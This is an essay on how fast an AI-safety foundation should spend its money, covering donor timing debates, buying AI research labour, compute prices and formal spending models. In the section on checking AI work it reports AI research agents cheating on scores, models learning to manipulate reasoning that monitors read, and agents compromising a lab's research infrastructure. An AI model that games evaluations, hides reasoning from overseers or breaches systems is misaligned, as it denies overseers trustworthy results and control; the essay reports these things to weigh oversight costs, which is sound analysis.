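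The table also assumes that money will still be useful in three years. Under the three example deadlines, a foundation that waits until the start of 2030 has a one-in-three chance of being in time. Multiplying by that chance lowers the best figure in the table from 2.3 to about 0.8, so giving now is better in every row. Someone who agrees with MacAskill that there is no hard deadline would make a much smaller adjustment.

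### Manifund's reply to MacAskill

Manifund's reply, published in August 2026, gives four reasons for a large donor to spend 30–50% of its budget before the end of 2029 instead of MacAskill's 5%.

Manifund's main argument is that giving will grow faster than investments in AI. Most of the future donors who expect dramatic progress have already invested in AI, and many hold shares that they can't yet sell. This growth matters if a donor's impact depends on its share of total giving. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the total. Manifund supposes that donors who can't yet sell will later give $100 billion a year. If the donor invests its $1 billion instead, and everyone's shares rise tenfold first, it will have $10 billion to give, but the others will be giving $1 trillion a year, so its share will be about 1%.

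The tenfold return applies to everyone in this example, so the foundation's share falls only because of the new money. But $100 billion a year is far above Ransohoff's estimate of at least $37 billion for all causes. If a tenth of her figure went to safety, on top of the present $1 billion, the foundation's share would fall from half to about 18%. That is still a large loss, though much smaller than the one Manifund describes. MacAskill and Davidson accept that crowding out is a problem. The best answer available to them is that AI labour will give donors much more to buy.

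Manifund also objects that humans will already have lost influence in the world MacAskill describes. He has suggested that donors could let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund replies that giving advanced AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting it take over. It would rather expand the use of AI for good while people still have some control. This is a strong objection to waiting until AI can run everything, but a weaker one to saving money for crunch time, when people are still in control. But crunch time may last only a few months, and a donor who is slightly late will be in the situation Manifund fears.

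Manifund thinks giving now also creates better opportunities for later, because organisations need time to grow and donors need practice. It doubts that people can usually go from small gifts to huge ones quickly, and names only the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as someone who has. MacAskill's worry that real-world learning is slow also supports preparing early, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much ordinary giving counts as preparation.

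Finally, Manifund thinks donors can find far more to fund than the hundreds of millions of dollars a year MacAskill has in mind. Its main example is elections. It expected people to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American election, and probably more in 2028, and it thinks having wise leaders during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Politics can absorb a lot of money, but the amount already spent is also a reason to expect an extra dollar to achieve little. American charitable foundations also can't legally fund candidates' campaigns. Manifund's other suggestions include giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, which lets chosen people make grants with a donor's money. Like any grantmaker, Manifund has an interest in donors giving sooner.

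Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a reader quoted under Manifund's post. He argued that by the time the invested money is ready, people will be dead or have lost, or they will be winning and have plenty of funding. In either case, the best chances to make a difference will be gone.

Carol N, who posted the reply for Manifund, attributed the disagreement to different aims. She said MacAskill thinks that even if humanity survives, some possible futures are far better than others, so steering towards the best ones is worth more than preventing a catastrophe. Someone with that aim can still use money after the danger has passed. The foundation with $1 billion aims only to lower the risk from superhuman AI, so it can't justify waiting for that reason.

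Manifund doesn't show how it arrived at 30–50%, and it took MacAskill's 5% from an unpublished draft. But for this foundation, Manifund's range looks easier to defend. To justify giving only 5% by the end of 2029, the foundation would have to believe that its investments will do extremely well, that the marginal value of giving will fall slowly as new money arrives, and that it will probably still have time to spend the rest.

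### Why small donors have less reason to wait

MacAskill and Davidson themselves think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. In the earlier example of a research field, a small donor who finds one of the best projects cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points per $10 million. A large donor who has already given $30 million cuts it by only 0.02 percentage points with the next $10 million.

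Suppose other donors' money will push the value of the next $10 million down to 0.015 points in three years, but invested money will grow tenfold and have a 50% chance of arriving in time. Each $10 million invested now is then worth 10 × 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.075 points. Giving the next $10 million now is worth 0.02 points for the large donor and 0.10 for the small donor, so the large donor should save it and the small donor should give now.

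This depends on finding good projects that larger funders have missed. Large funders can take three to six months to decide, and they often prefer established organisations, so they are more likely to have missed new projects. Small donors can also be useful in politics. American law caps direct gifts to a candidate's campaign at about $7,000 per donor, so a campaign may need many small donors more than it needs a single rich one.

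A foundation with $1 billion has a budget of less than half a percent of the roughly $275 billion that Anthropic, its staff and its founders have set aside or pledged. If it gave 5% before the end of 2029, it would spend $50 million and have to turn down many of the good opportunities that MacAskill sees. For a donor with $20 billion, giving the same share would mean spending $1 billion, which could be enough to fund most of them.

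## Buying AI labour in the last period

The strongest reason for holding money back is that, by waiting until the last period, a foundation could pay for computing time instead of salaries and avoid the shortage of skilled people. It could have thousands of AI researchers at work within days, if the models are good enough and somebody will sell it access to them.

### From salaries to computing time

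Cotra told 80,000 Hours that in a few years AI might be better than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded. Most of the money that went to salaries should then, she said, go to renting chips or buying API credits, which pay for the use of a company's models. AI systems would do much the same mix of research, policy analysis and advocacy as those people had done.

Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the funder might do best to have billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very quickly. Cotra broadly agreed. Open Philanthropy was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and API credits for many of its grantees. She proposed accounting for this money separately, so that staff could see whether its share of all grants was rising in line with AI's abilities. Grantees would also keep testing whether AI could do their work. If AI became very good at one kind of research,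 such as mathematics, grantmakers could move money to that field before crunch time.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence of what such money could buy. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test that imitates the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers look for ways to help the stronger model outperform its teacher. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it could.

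Two human researchers spent seven days improving the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, running their own experiments and sharing the results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the cost of training models.

The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, two subjects the agents had not worked on. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Anthropic tested only one idea in that trial, so the result is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models. Anthropic had also chosen a task with one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

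*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader test. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to leak private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip and saw how the trained model scored on several public tests. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

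The agents' best methods closed part of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The share closed was lowest for sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong), at 26%, and highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), at 96%. For deception it was 82%. For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

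For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts while the people couldn't revise their ideas. More surprisingly, starting the agents off with a human idea didn't help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model access, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers, though the $4 excludes the chips used for training.

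Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a funder would want in the last period, when each generation of AI may have to help align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the safety gap. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training had closed 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only those ten faults.

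### Work that AI does less well

In all these experiments, people had already decided what counted as success. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good tests. Without a test, the agents have no score to improve, and some of the most dangerous faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them.

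AI has done much worse when it had to design the research itself. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers as if for a conference. They rejected both, saying that the experiments were poorly motivated, the work wasn't new and the prose was impenetrable. Claude had handled the engineering, but it settled on a few approaches early and had trouble abandoning them. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

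OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday a person did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model access a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days, so AI labour already costs about as much as many salaries. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

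A foundation can therefore already buy useful AI labour to fix faults that people know how to measure. It still needs people to decide which faults matter and to do much of the policy work, where Cotra expects AI to help less.

### Whether companies will sell their best models

Cotra thinks outsiders will probably be able to buy good AI labour at the start of crunch time. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other, so a company that turned customers away would lose money to its rivals and annoy its investors.

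She is much less sure about what happens next. If two companies follow the same path one month apart, the leader's AI is about 6% better when AI ability doubles every year, but twice as good when it doubles every month. A company with a twofold lead might keep its best model for its own research and sell a weaker one.

Security restrictions could also make AI labour harder to buy. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. If a company's own researchers can lose easy access to such a model, outside customers may have to wait even longer for it.

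A foundation could try to secure access in advance by asking several companies to promise that approved safety groups can use their best internal models within days of their own staff getting them. It needs only one company to keep its promise. If three companies each have an even chance of doing so, independently of one another, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. But they would face the same competitive pressure at the same time, so the chance is lower than that. Suing for damages afterwards wouldn't help much, because the foundation would need access to models rather than money.

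The foundation could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on chips it owns or rents. No company can withdraw these models. But if they are six months behind the best models and crunch time lasts six months, the foundation won't have models as good as the best ones at the start of crunch time until crunch time ends.

### When computing time becomes expensive

Even if companies are willing to sell, they may charge far more than they do now. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that the price of a chip depends on the value of the work it can do. If one Nvidia H100 chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, about 15 times the market price when he wrote.

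Patel doesn't expect supply to catch up soon. AI companies' computing power roughly triples each year, which he attributes to better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and production shifting to AI from other devices (1.8 times). That shift will start to run out by the end of 2027. Market prices have risen more than 40% since February.

For the foundation, the arithmetic is discouraging at first. Its $1 billion would rent about 60,000 chips for a year at the price when Patel wrote. If its investments grow tenfold and computing time costs 15 times as much, its $10 billion will rent 40,000, a third fewer. Waiting then wins only if each hour of computing does more than 1.5 times as much for safety as an hour does today. The last column of this table allows for an even chance that the money arrives too late to help:

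| Growth of investments | Rise in the price of computing | Computing the money buys, compared with today | Productivity per hour needed to break even | Needed if there is a 50% chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 times | 15 times | 8% | 13 times | 26 times |
| 3 times | 15 times | 20% | 5 times | 10 times |
| 10 times | 15 times | 67% | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 333% | 0.3 times | 0.6 times |

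The first row uses the ordinary return of 5% a year for three years. At that return, waiting to buy AI labour makes sense only if AI becomes far better at safety research.

Patel's high price assumes that a chip can do a human engineer's job, so productivity would rise along with the price. If a chip can then do a safety researcher's job too, money that has grown tenfold would buy more research than the original sum buys today, as long as a chip today does less than two-thirds of that job. That seems very likely for open-ended research, but it is less clear for fixing measurable faults, because agents already find good fixes for a few dollars an hour. The foundation should buy those fixes now, while computing is relatively cheap, and save its money for work that today's models can't do.

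If Patel is right, a chip in crunch time would cost about as much as the person it replaces. The advantage of AI labour is that a foundation could rent 40,000 chips at once, even though it could never find that many safety researchers to hire.

Patel's estimate may be too high. Millions of additional engineers might make each one less valuable, though Patel doubts this because economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run. One of his readers suggested that the yearly price could fall to $50,000 once AI has taken over coding. That price, shown in the last row of the table, is three times the market price when Patel wrote, and it would make waiting look much better.

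According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a shortage of compute is probably near if present trends continue, and would raise the price of the most capable systems. But smaller, cheaper models are improving fast enough to match today's best ones soon. A foundation might therefore pay less later for a task that today's best model can do, even while the newest models become more expensive.

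Cotra suggests two ways to guard against high prices. In one, a foundation could buy chips, rent them to businesses until crunch time, then use them for safety work. It would still need an AI company's permission to run the latest models on them. The chips would also become outdated. If new chips improve by 1.4 times a year, a three-year-old chip does just over a third as much work as a new one.

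Or the foundation could hold shares in Nvidia and other companies that should gain when computing becomes expensive. This is a reason to keep AI shares, even though their value tends to rise and fall with other donors' giving. A foundation that moves everything into a steady fund might find it can afford almost no computing in crunch time. Shares are an imperfect hedge, though, because their prices already reflect some of the expected demand and could fall while computing stays expensive.

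### Steps that more computing can't shorten

Building factories, negotiating treaties and doing research in which each insight depends on the last all take time, however many AI systems work on them. Experiments may be another limit, since even a thousand brilliant AI researchers won't achieve much if they have to take turns on the same few chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is for AI research in general. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers' labour and computing power, which is how readily one can replace the other. Extra labour can largely make up for scarce computing if the elasticity is above 1, while an elasticity of 0 means that research needs the two in fixed proportions.

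Treating all computing alike gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58. Counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gives an estimate of approximately zero. Suppose labour and computing matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by ten while computing stays the same. The first estimate implies about 4.6 times as much research, and the second implies no increase. With only 27 observations, many based on rough guesses, the data can't show which estimate is right.

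If the second estimate is more accurate for safety, a foundation will have to pay for large experiments as well as AI researchers, so its money will buy less research. Chen and colleagues note that their agents could try so many ideas because each training run took half an hour. Some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, they warn, so alignment may improve more slowly than AI's abilities. They suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed and looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Funders could pay for both before crunch time.

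### Checking the work

AI labour is useful only if people can rely on the results, and agents in both of Anthropic's experiments sometimes cheated. In the first, one agent ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick whichever answer came up most often. In the second, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and none of the methods that the researchers reported as the best came from cheating.

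Those agents weren't trying very hard to hide what they did. A more capable system with aims of its own might try hard, and checking may be getting harder. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they answer. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that this method is becoming less reliable as models learn to manipulate their own reasoning and do more without writing anything down.

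The usual remedies are to keep some tests hidden from the agents, have a second AI inspect their work and have people check the results. Human checking brings back part of the shortage of people that AI labour was supposed to remove. If one person can check the work of 20 AI researchers, 40,000 AI researchers need 2,000 human checkers. If the foundation checks less, it gets more research but takes a bigger risk of acting on work that is wrong or that an AI has sabotaged. This is another reason to start training people now to judge research done by AI.

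### What companies have promised

The leading AI companies also plan to use AI to make AI safe. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives as its reason that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects it could also do safety work. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but sees automating AI research and alignment research as more urgent.

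A donor cannot tell from any of this how much computing power will go to safety. Cotra noted in 2025 that the companies had given no figure for crunch time, and neither OpenAI's September report nor Pachocki's essay gives one.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, puts the team's share at 1–2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May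 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of what it had at the start is less than 1% of what it has three years later. For a promise to still matter in crunch time, it would have to be for a share of the company's current computing power, with a clear definition of safety work and somebody outside the company to check it.

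According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

Companies can move computing power to safety quickly when they are frightened enough. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Until August 6, most of the computing for that kind of training on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. But when OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its researchers moved much of the freed computing to training and experiments on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

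Wiblin asked whether companies could sign a contract to spend, say, half their computing on safety, so that none of them would fall behind. Cotra thought this would probably break competition law. A legal requirement would need regulators with deep technical knowledge, because companies could label all sorts of work as safety research. She would at least like companies to report how much human and AI labour they use for safety and how much for making AI more capable.

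### How much donors could add

Donors' budgets are small compared with what these companies spend. Patel reports that Google is paying $900 million a month to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX. The foundation's $1 billion would cover that one contract for about five weeks. If the foundation had $10 billion in crunch time but the rent had risen 15-fold, it could pay for about three weeks.

A small budget can still matter if companies neglect safety. Suppose the companies together have AI labour equivalent to 2 million people, and the foundation can buy the equivalent of 40,000 for safety work. If the companies put only 0.1% of their labour into safety, the equivalent of 2,000 people, the foundation raises the total to 21 times what it was. If they put in 20%, or 400,000, the foundation adds only 10%. Assuming that each doubling of safety labour reduces risk by the same amount, the foundation's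 money reduces risk about 32 times as much in the first case. A donor who saves for AI labour is therefore partly betting that the companies won't do much safety work themselves. But companies that neglect safety because of competitive pressure may also be the least willing to sell their computing power.

As with grants today, the foundation would probably do more good by paying for things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent checks of their safety claims, defences against engineered pathogens or ways for rival countries to verify a treaty. Much of this work still lacks clear tests of whether an AI has done it well, so a foundation that hopes to buy AI labour for it in crunch time should start paying people to develop those tests now.

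## Calculating a spending schedule

A spending schedule depends on estimates of when the point of no return might come, how fast unspent money will grow, and how much late work will help. A two-period formula shows how these estimates combine.

### A model with two periods

Suppose the foundation spends a share *x* of its budget now and invests the rest, which grows by a factor *G*. With probability *q*, superhuman AI arrives before the foundation can use the invested money, which is then worthless. Otherwise, later work is *e* times as effective as work done now. Each period's output is the square root of its spending, so doubling the output takes four times the money.

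If the whole budget counts as 1, the expected output is:

√*x* + (1 − *q*) × *e* × √(*G*(1 − *x*))

Moving a little money from later to now adds 1/(2√*x*) per dollar to the first term and takes (1 − *q*)*e*√*G*/(2√(1 − *x*)) from the second. At the best split, the gain equals the loss:

√(1 − *x*)/√*x* = (1 − *q*)*e*√*G*

Squaring both sides and solving for *x* gives the share to spend now:

*x* = 1/(1 + (1 − *q*)²*e*²*G*)

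Here is what the formula gives for the foundation with $1 billion:

| Chance of being too late (*q*) | Growth of money (*G*) | Effectiveness of late work (*e*) | Share to spend now | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 58% | $576m |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 | 13% | $131m |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 3 | 45% | $451m |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 17% | $169m |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 | 95% | $953m |

The third row is close to the foundation's position if it holds money until 2030, since two of its three example deadlines will have passed by then. In the last row, other donors have become so rich that money spent late does a tenth as much good.

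The formula squares *e* but not *G*, because ten times the money buys only about 3.2 times the output. Doubling the effectiveness of late work therefore changes the best split as much as quadrupling the investment return.

The formula also helps explain the disagreement between MacAskill and Manifund over how much to give before the end of 2029. They could agree about both returns and dates and still recommend very different budgets if they disagree about how effective late work will be. Suppose saved money grows tenfold and has a 30% chance of being too late. MacAskill's 5% is then right if late work is about twice as effective as early work, and Manifund's 30–50% is right if late work is between 0.45 and 0.7 times as effective.

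A wrong guess reduces output less than one might expect from the table. If late work is three times as effective, a foundation that spends 58% now instead of 13% gets about 12% less than the best possible output.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that early work doesn't make later work easier and that there is no warning before superhuman AI arrives. It also treats every unit of output as equally valuable, even though the last few units before a problem is solved might matter far more than the first few.

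### Cook and Corlouer's equations

The 2022 model by Cook and Corlouer includes all of these. A single funder controls all the money for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence. Research covers safety knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws.

The model works in six steps:

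1. **Money.** The funder's capital *M* grows at a rate *r* and falls with spending on research (*x*<sub>R</sub>) and influence (*x*<sub>I</sub>):

   d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*<sub>R</sub> − *x*<sub>I</sub>

2. **Research.** Spending adds to the stock of research *R*, part of which goes out of date each year:

   d*R*/d*t* = *x*<sub>R</sub><sup>*η*<sub>R</sub></sup> × *R*<sup>*α*<sub>R</sub></sup> − *λ*<sub>R</sub>*R*

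The exponent *η*<sub>R</sub> sets how fast returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3, so doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. *α*<sub>R</sub> sets whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and *λ*<sub>R</sub> is the share of existing research lost each year, about 3%.

3. **Influence.** The equation for influence *I* has the same form, with an extra factor *c* for competition:

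   d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *x*<sub>I</sub><sup>*η*<sub>I</sub></sup> × *I*<sup>*α*<sub>I</sub></sup> − *λ*<sub>I</sub>*I*

Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in under three years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. By the paper's estimate, a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and will eventually buy only 2% as much.

4. **Preparedness.** The two stocks combine into one number:

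   *S* = (*γR*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*I*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *γ* is the weight on research. If *ρ* is 1, research can fully replace influence. If *ρ* is very negative, whichever is scarcer limits the result.

5. **Chance of success.** If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

   *Q*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*l*(*S* − *S*<sub>0</sub>)))

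The curve is nearly flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. *S*<sub>0</sub> is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success, and *l* is the steepness.

6. **Total.** Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder weights the chance of success at each date by the probability *p*(*t*) of arrival then:

   *U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × exp(−*dt*) d*t*

   The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, allows for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

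Ignoring the discount, if AGI could arrive only in 2030 or 2040, with equal probability, *U* would be the average of the two chances of success. The best schedule is the one that maximizes *U*.

Cook and Corlouer calculate the best spending schedule using optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path over time. The method assigns money, research and influence each a "shadow price", which is how much one more unit would add to *U*. On the best path, the last dollar spent on research adds as much to *U* as the last dollar spent on influence or one more dollar saved. If spending on research added more, the funder would do more of it until diminishing returns removed the difference. A computer has to solve the equations numerically, and it sometimes finds a good schedule that isn't the best one.

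Users can change about 40 settings. Cook and Corlouer admit that some of their own guesses had only about five minutes' thought behind them.

### Between 5% and 35% a year

The recommended schedule depends mainly on when AGI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, and how much larger *U* is than under a constant 4% a year. It gives ranges for two of the hard cases because Cook and Corlouer quote more than one spending rate for them.

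| Difficulty | Median 2030: spend | Median 2030: gain | Median 2040: spend | Median 2040: gain | Median 2050: spend | Median 2050: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 38% | 18% | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium | 30% | 39% | 12% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Hard | 35% | 12% | 6–8% | 6% | 5–9% | 2% |

The gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 20% chance of success to about 28%. The gains are also lower bounds, partly because there may be better schedules than the ones the computer found. Research and influence each get about half of the money.

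The hard case calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off, because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases. Ten extra units of preparedness raise that chance from 25% to 71% in the easy case and from 10% to 23% in the medium case, but only from 4% to about 6% in the hard case. A funder facing the hard case has to build up a lot of preparedness before extra work makes much difference. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let its money grow and aim for the steep part of the curve later. If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, it has to spend sooner because there is no time for the money to grow.

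The best schedule is also faster for a richer funder, who can go straight to the steep part of the curve. In one set of runs, 50% more starting money raised *U* by 22%. On those figures, a 15% gain in *U* from better timing is worth about as much as a third more starting money.

The 35% figure assumes that the funder knows the difficulty and all the other settings. When Cook and Corlouer allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them at once, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These runs used few samples and a wide range of arrival dates, but they give much weaker support for a large increase in spending than the table does, and 4% a year is within the recommended range.

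A later extension of the model estimates how much a funder loses by being wrong about when superhuman AI will arrive. If a funder has planned for a median arrival date of 2039 and learns that 2027 is right, switching to the best schedule for 2027 raises *U* by 35–40% at medium difficulty. A funder who makes the opposite mistake gains about 20% by correcting it. Changing a probability by less than ten percentage points makes almost no difference, so small disagreements between forecasters needn't worry a funder.

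One reader of the 2022 work thought such a large increase in spending would clearly be a mistake, and tried to work out which part of the model was wrong. Lavish spending might damage the field's reputation, or funders might already have paid for everything worth funding. The model allows for neither possibility because it assumes an endless supply of projects, each only slightly worse than the last.

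### Why a warning raises spending beforehand

Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a moment when funders learn exactly how soon AGI will arrive and can make a last effort. If funders spent 10% of their money over the final six months, *U* was 36% higher than with no warning. If they spent 20% over the final year, it was 56% higher.

Here, knowing that a warning was coming raised spending before it arrived, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. In the two-period formula, by contrast, better late opportunities always lower the share to spend now. Cook and Corlouer suspect that a warning works like extra money, by bringing the steep part of the curve within reach.

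In the medium case, for example, the chance of success starts at 10%. If early spending adds five units of preparedness and there is no warning, the chance rises to 15.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If a warning lets funders add ten units at the last minute, those units alone raise the chance to 23%, and the five early units raise it further to 33%. The same early work now adds 10 points instead of 5.5 because the last-minute work has moved preparedness to a steeper part of the curve.

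The effect reverses if the outlook is already good. If the chance of success starts at 60%, the same early work adds about 11 percentage points without the warning but only 7 with it, because the curve flattens towards the top. So whether an expected warning favors spending now or saving depends partly on how likely success already is.

The model contains two other reasons not to save for the warning. First, funders can use only a tenth or a fifth of their money after the warning, so most of their savings are wasted. Second, last-minute work is more productive when it builds on existing research and influence. If funders double their stock of either beforehand, the same amount of late spending adds about 23% more to it.

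### Serial and parallel research

The model's optimal spending schedule is also faster when research is very serial, so that progress makes each further step more expensive, and when it is very parallel, so that progress opens up more problems to work on at once. Cook and Corlouer found the parallel result less surprising and left the serial result for later work.

The research equation suggests an explanation for both. Ignore the research that goes out of date, start from nothing, and count each year's effort as spending to the power 0.3. Total research then depends on total effort in the following way:

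- In the serial case (*α*<sub>R</sub> = −0.5), twice the effort gives 1.6 times the research.
- In the standard case (*α*<sub>R</sub> = 0), it gives twice the research.
- In the parallel case (*α*<sub>R</sub> = 0.5), it gives four times the research.

When research is serial, the first efforts achieve the most and a large fund saved for later buys little, so it makes sense to do the productive early work soon in case AGI comes early. When research is parallel, early effort makes later work cheaper, so spending works like a high-return investment. Both interpretations of the equation are plausible, but they would need testing in the full model.

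Ord's serial depth includes steps that no amount of money can speed up, whereas in Cook and Corlouer's model a funder can always buy faster progress at a high enough price. A project with a fixed lead time therefore has to start even earlier than the model implies.

### Trammell's objections and Cook's replies

Philip Trammell, the economist who made the case for patient philanthropy, thought the general approach was right for someone who could direct the whole AI safety budget. But he found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. His main example was that the value of spending after the warning, compared with spending before it, changes with the unit used to measure money.

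The problem comes from using different exponents for the two periods. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy very little extra research after a warning, so they lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion at each stage:

| Unit of money | Output before the warning | Output after the warning | After, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 501 | 2.8 | 0.6% |
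| Millions of dollars | 7.9 | 1.4 | 18% |
| Billions of dollars | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In one row, $1 billion looks almost useless after the warning, while in another it looks as useful as before. For amounts below one unit, the lower exponent even makes late spending look better, the opposite of what Cook and Corlouer intended.

Cook replied that this mistake can't affect the main results because they assume no spending after a warning. He had also measured money in millions and started with thousands of these units, which avoids the reversal. He proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying late output by a constant, much as *e* works in the two-period formula. Later he called the existing method "subtly problematic" and wrote that he hadn't recalculated the results. The exact gains of 36% and 56% therefore deserve little weight, but the argument about the steep part of the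 curve doesn't depend on the unit.

Trammell's other objection was that a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider what the others will do and how they will respond to its choices. The problem then becomes a game, which soon gets too complicated to solve. Trammell accepted that treating AI safety funders as one actor might still be the better guide. Cook thought this worked well enough because the funders shared a goal, and he guessed that their work didn't much change how AI companies behaved.

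That simplification looks worse in 2026, now that thousands of Anthropic's staff and shareholders are becoming donors. The simplification also means the foundation shouldn't just apply the model's percentage to its own budget. Suppose donors together have $40 billion for AI safety, the low end of the estimates made before Anthropic's listing, and spend $1 billion a year. If the best rate for the group is 5% a year, they should be spending $2 billion, and the foundation could close that gap by spending its entire budget in the first year. If the best rate is 25%, they should be spending $10 billion, and they would still fall far short even if the foundation spent its whole budget. If other donors spend too slowly, a small funder that shares their goal should spend much faster than the group's ideal rate.

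### A peak after the likeliest arrival date

Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the funder's resource is capacity: people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, as well as money. Capacity grows by itself, at first by 40% a year and later by 20%. The funder can turn some of it into direct work, such as applying safety methods to current systems. This work loses about 40% of its value each year. In the model's schedule, the funder uses 5–10% of capacity a year for direct work if the median arrival date is 2030, and no more than about 3% a year at first if the median is 2040 or 2050.

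In every case, the heaviest crunching begins after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One reader found this odd enough to wonder whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer's explanation is that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. If capacity grows by 20% in a year and arrival becomes 10% less likely, a unit of capacity held for another year is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much.

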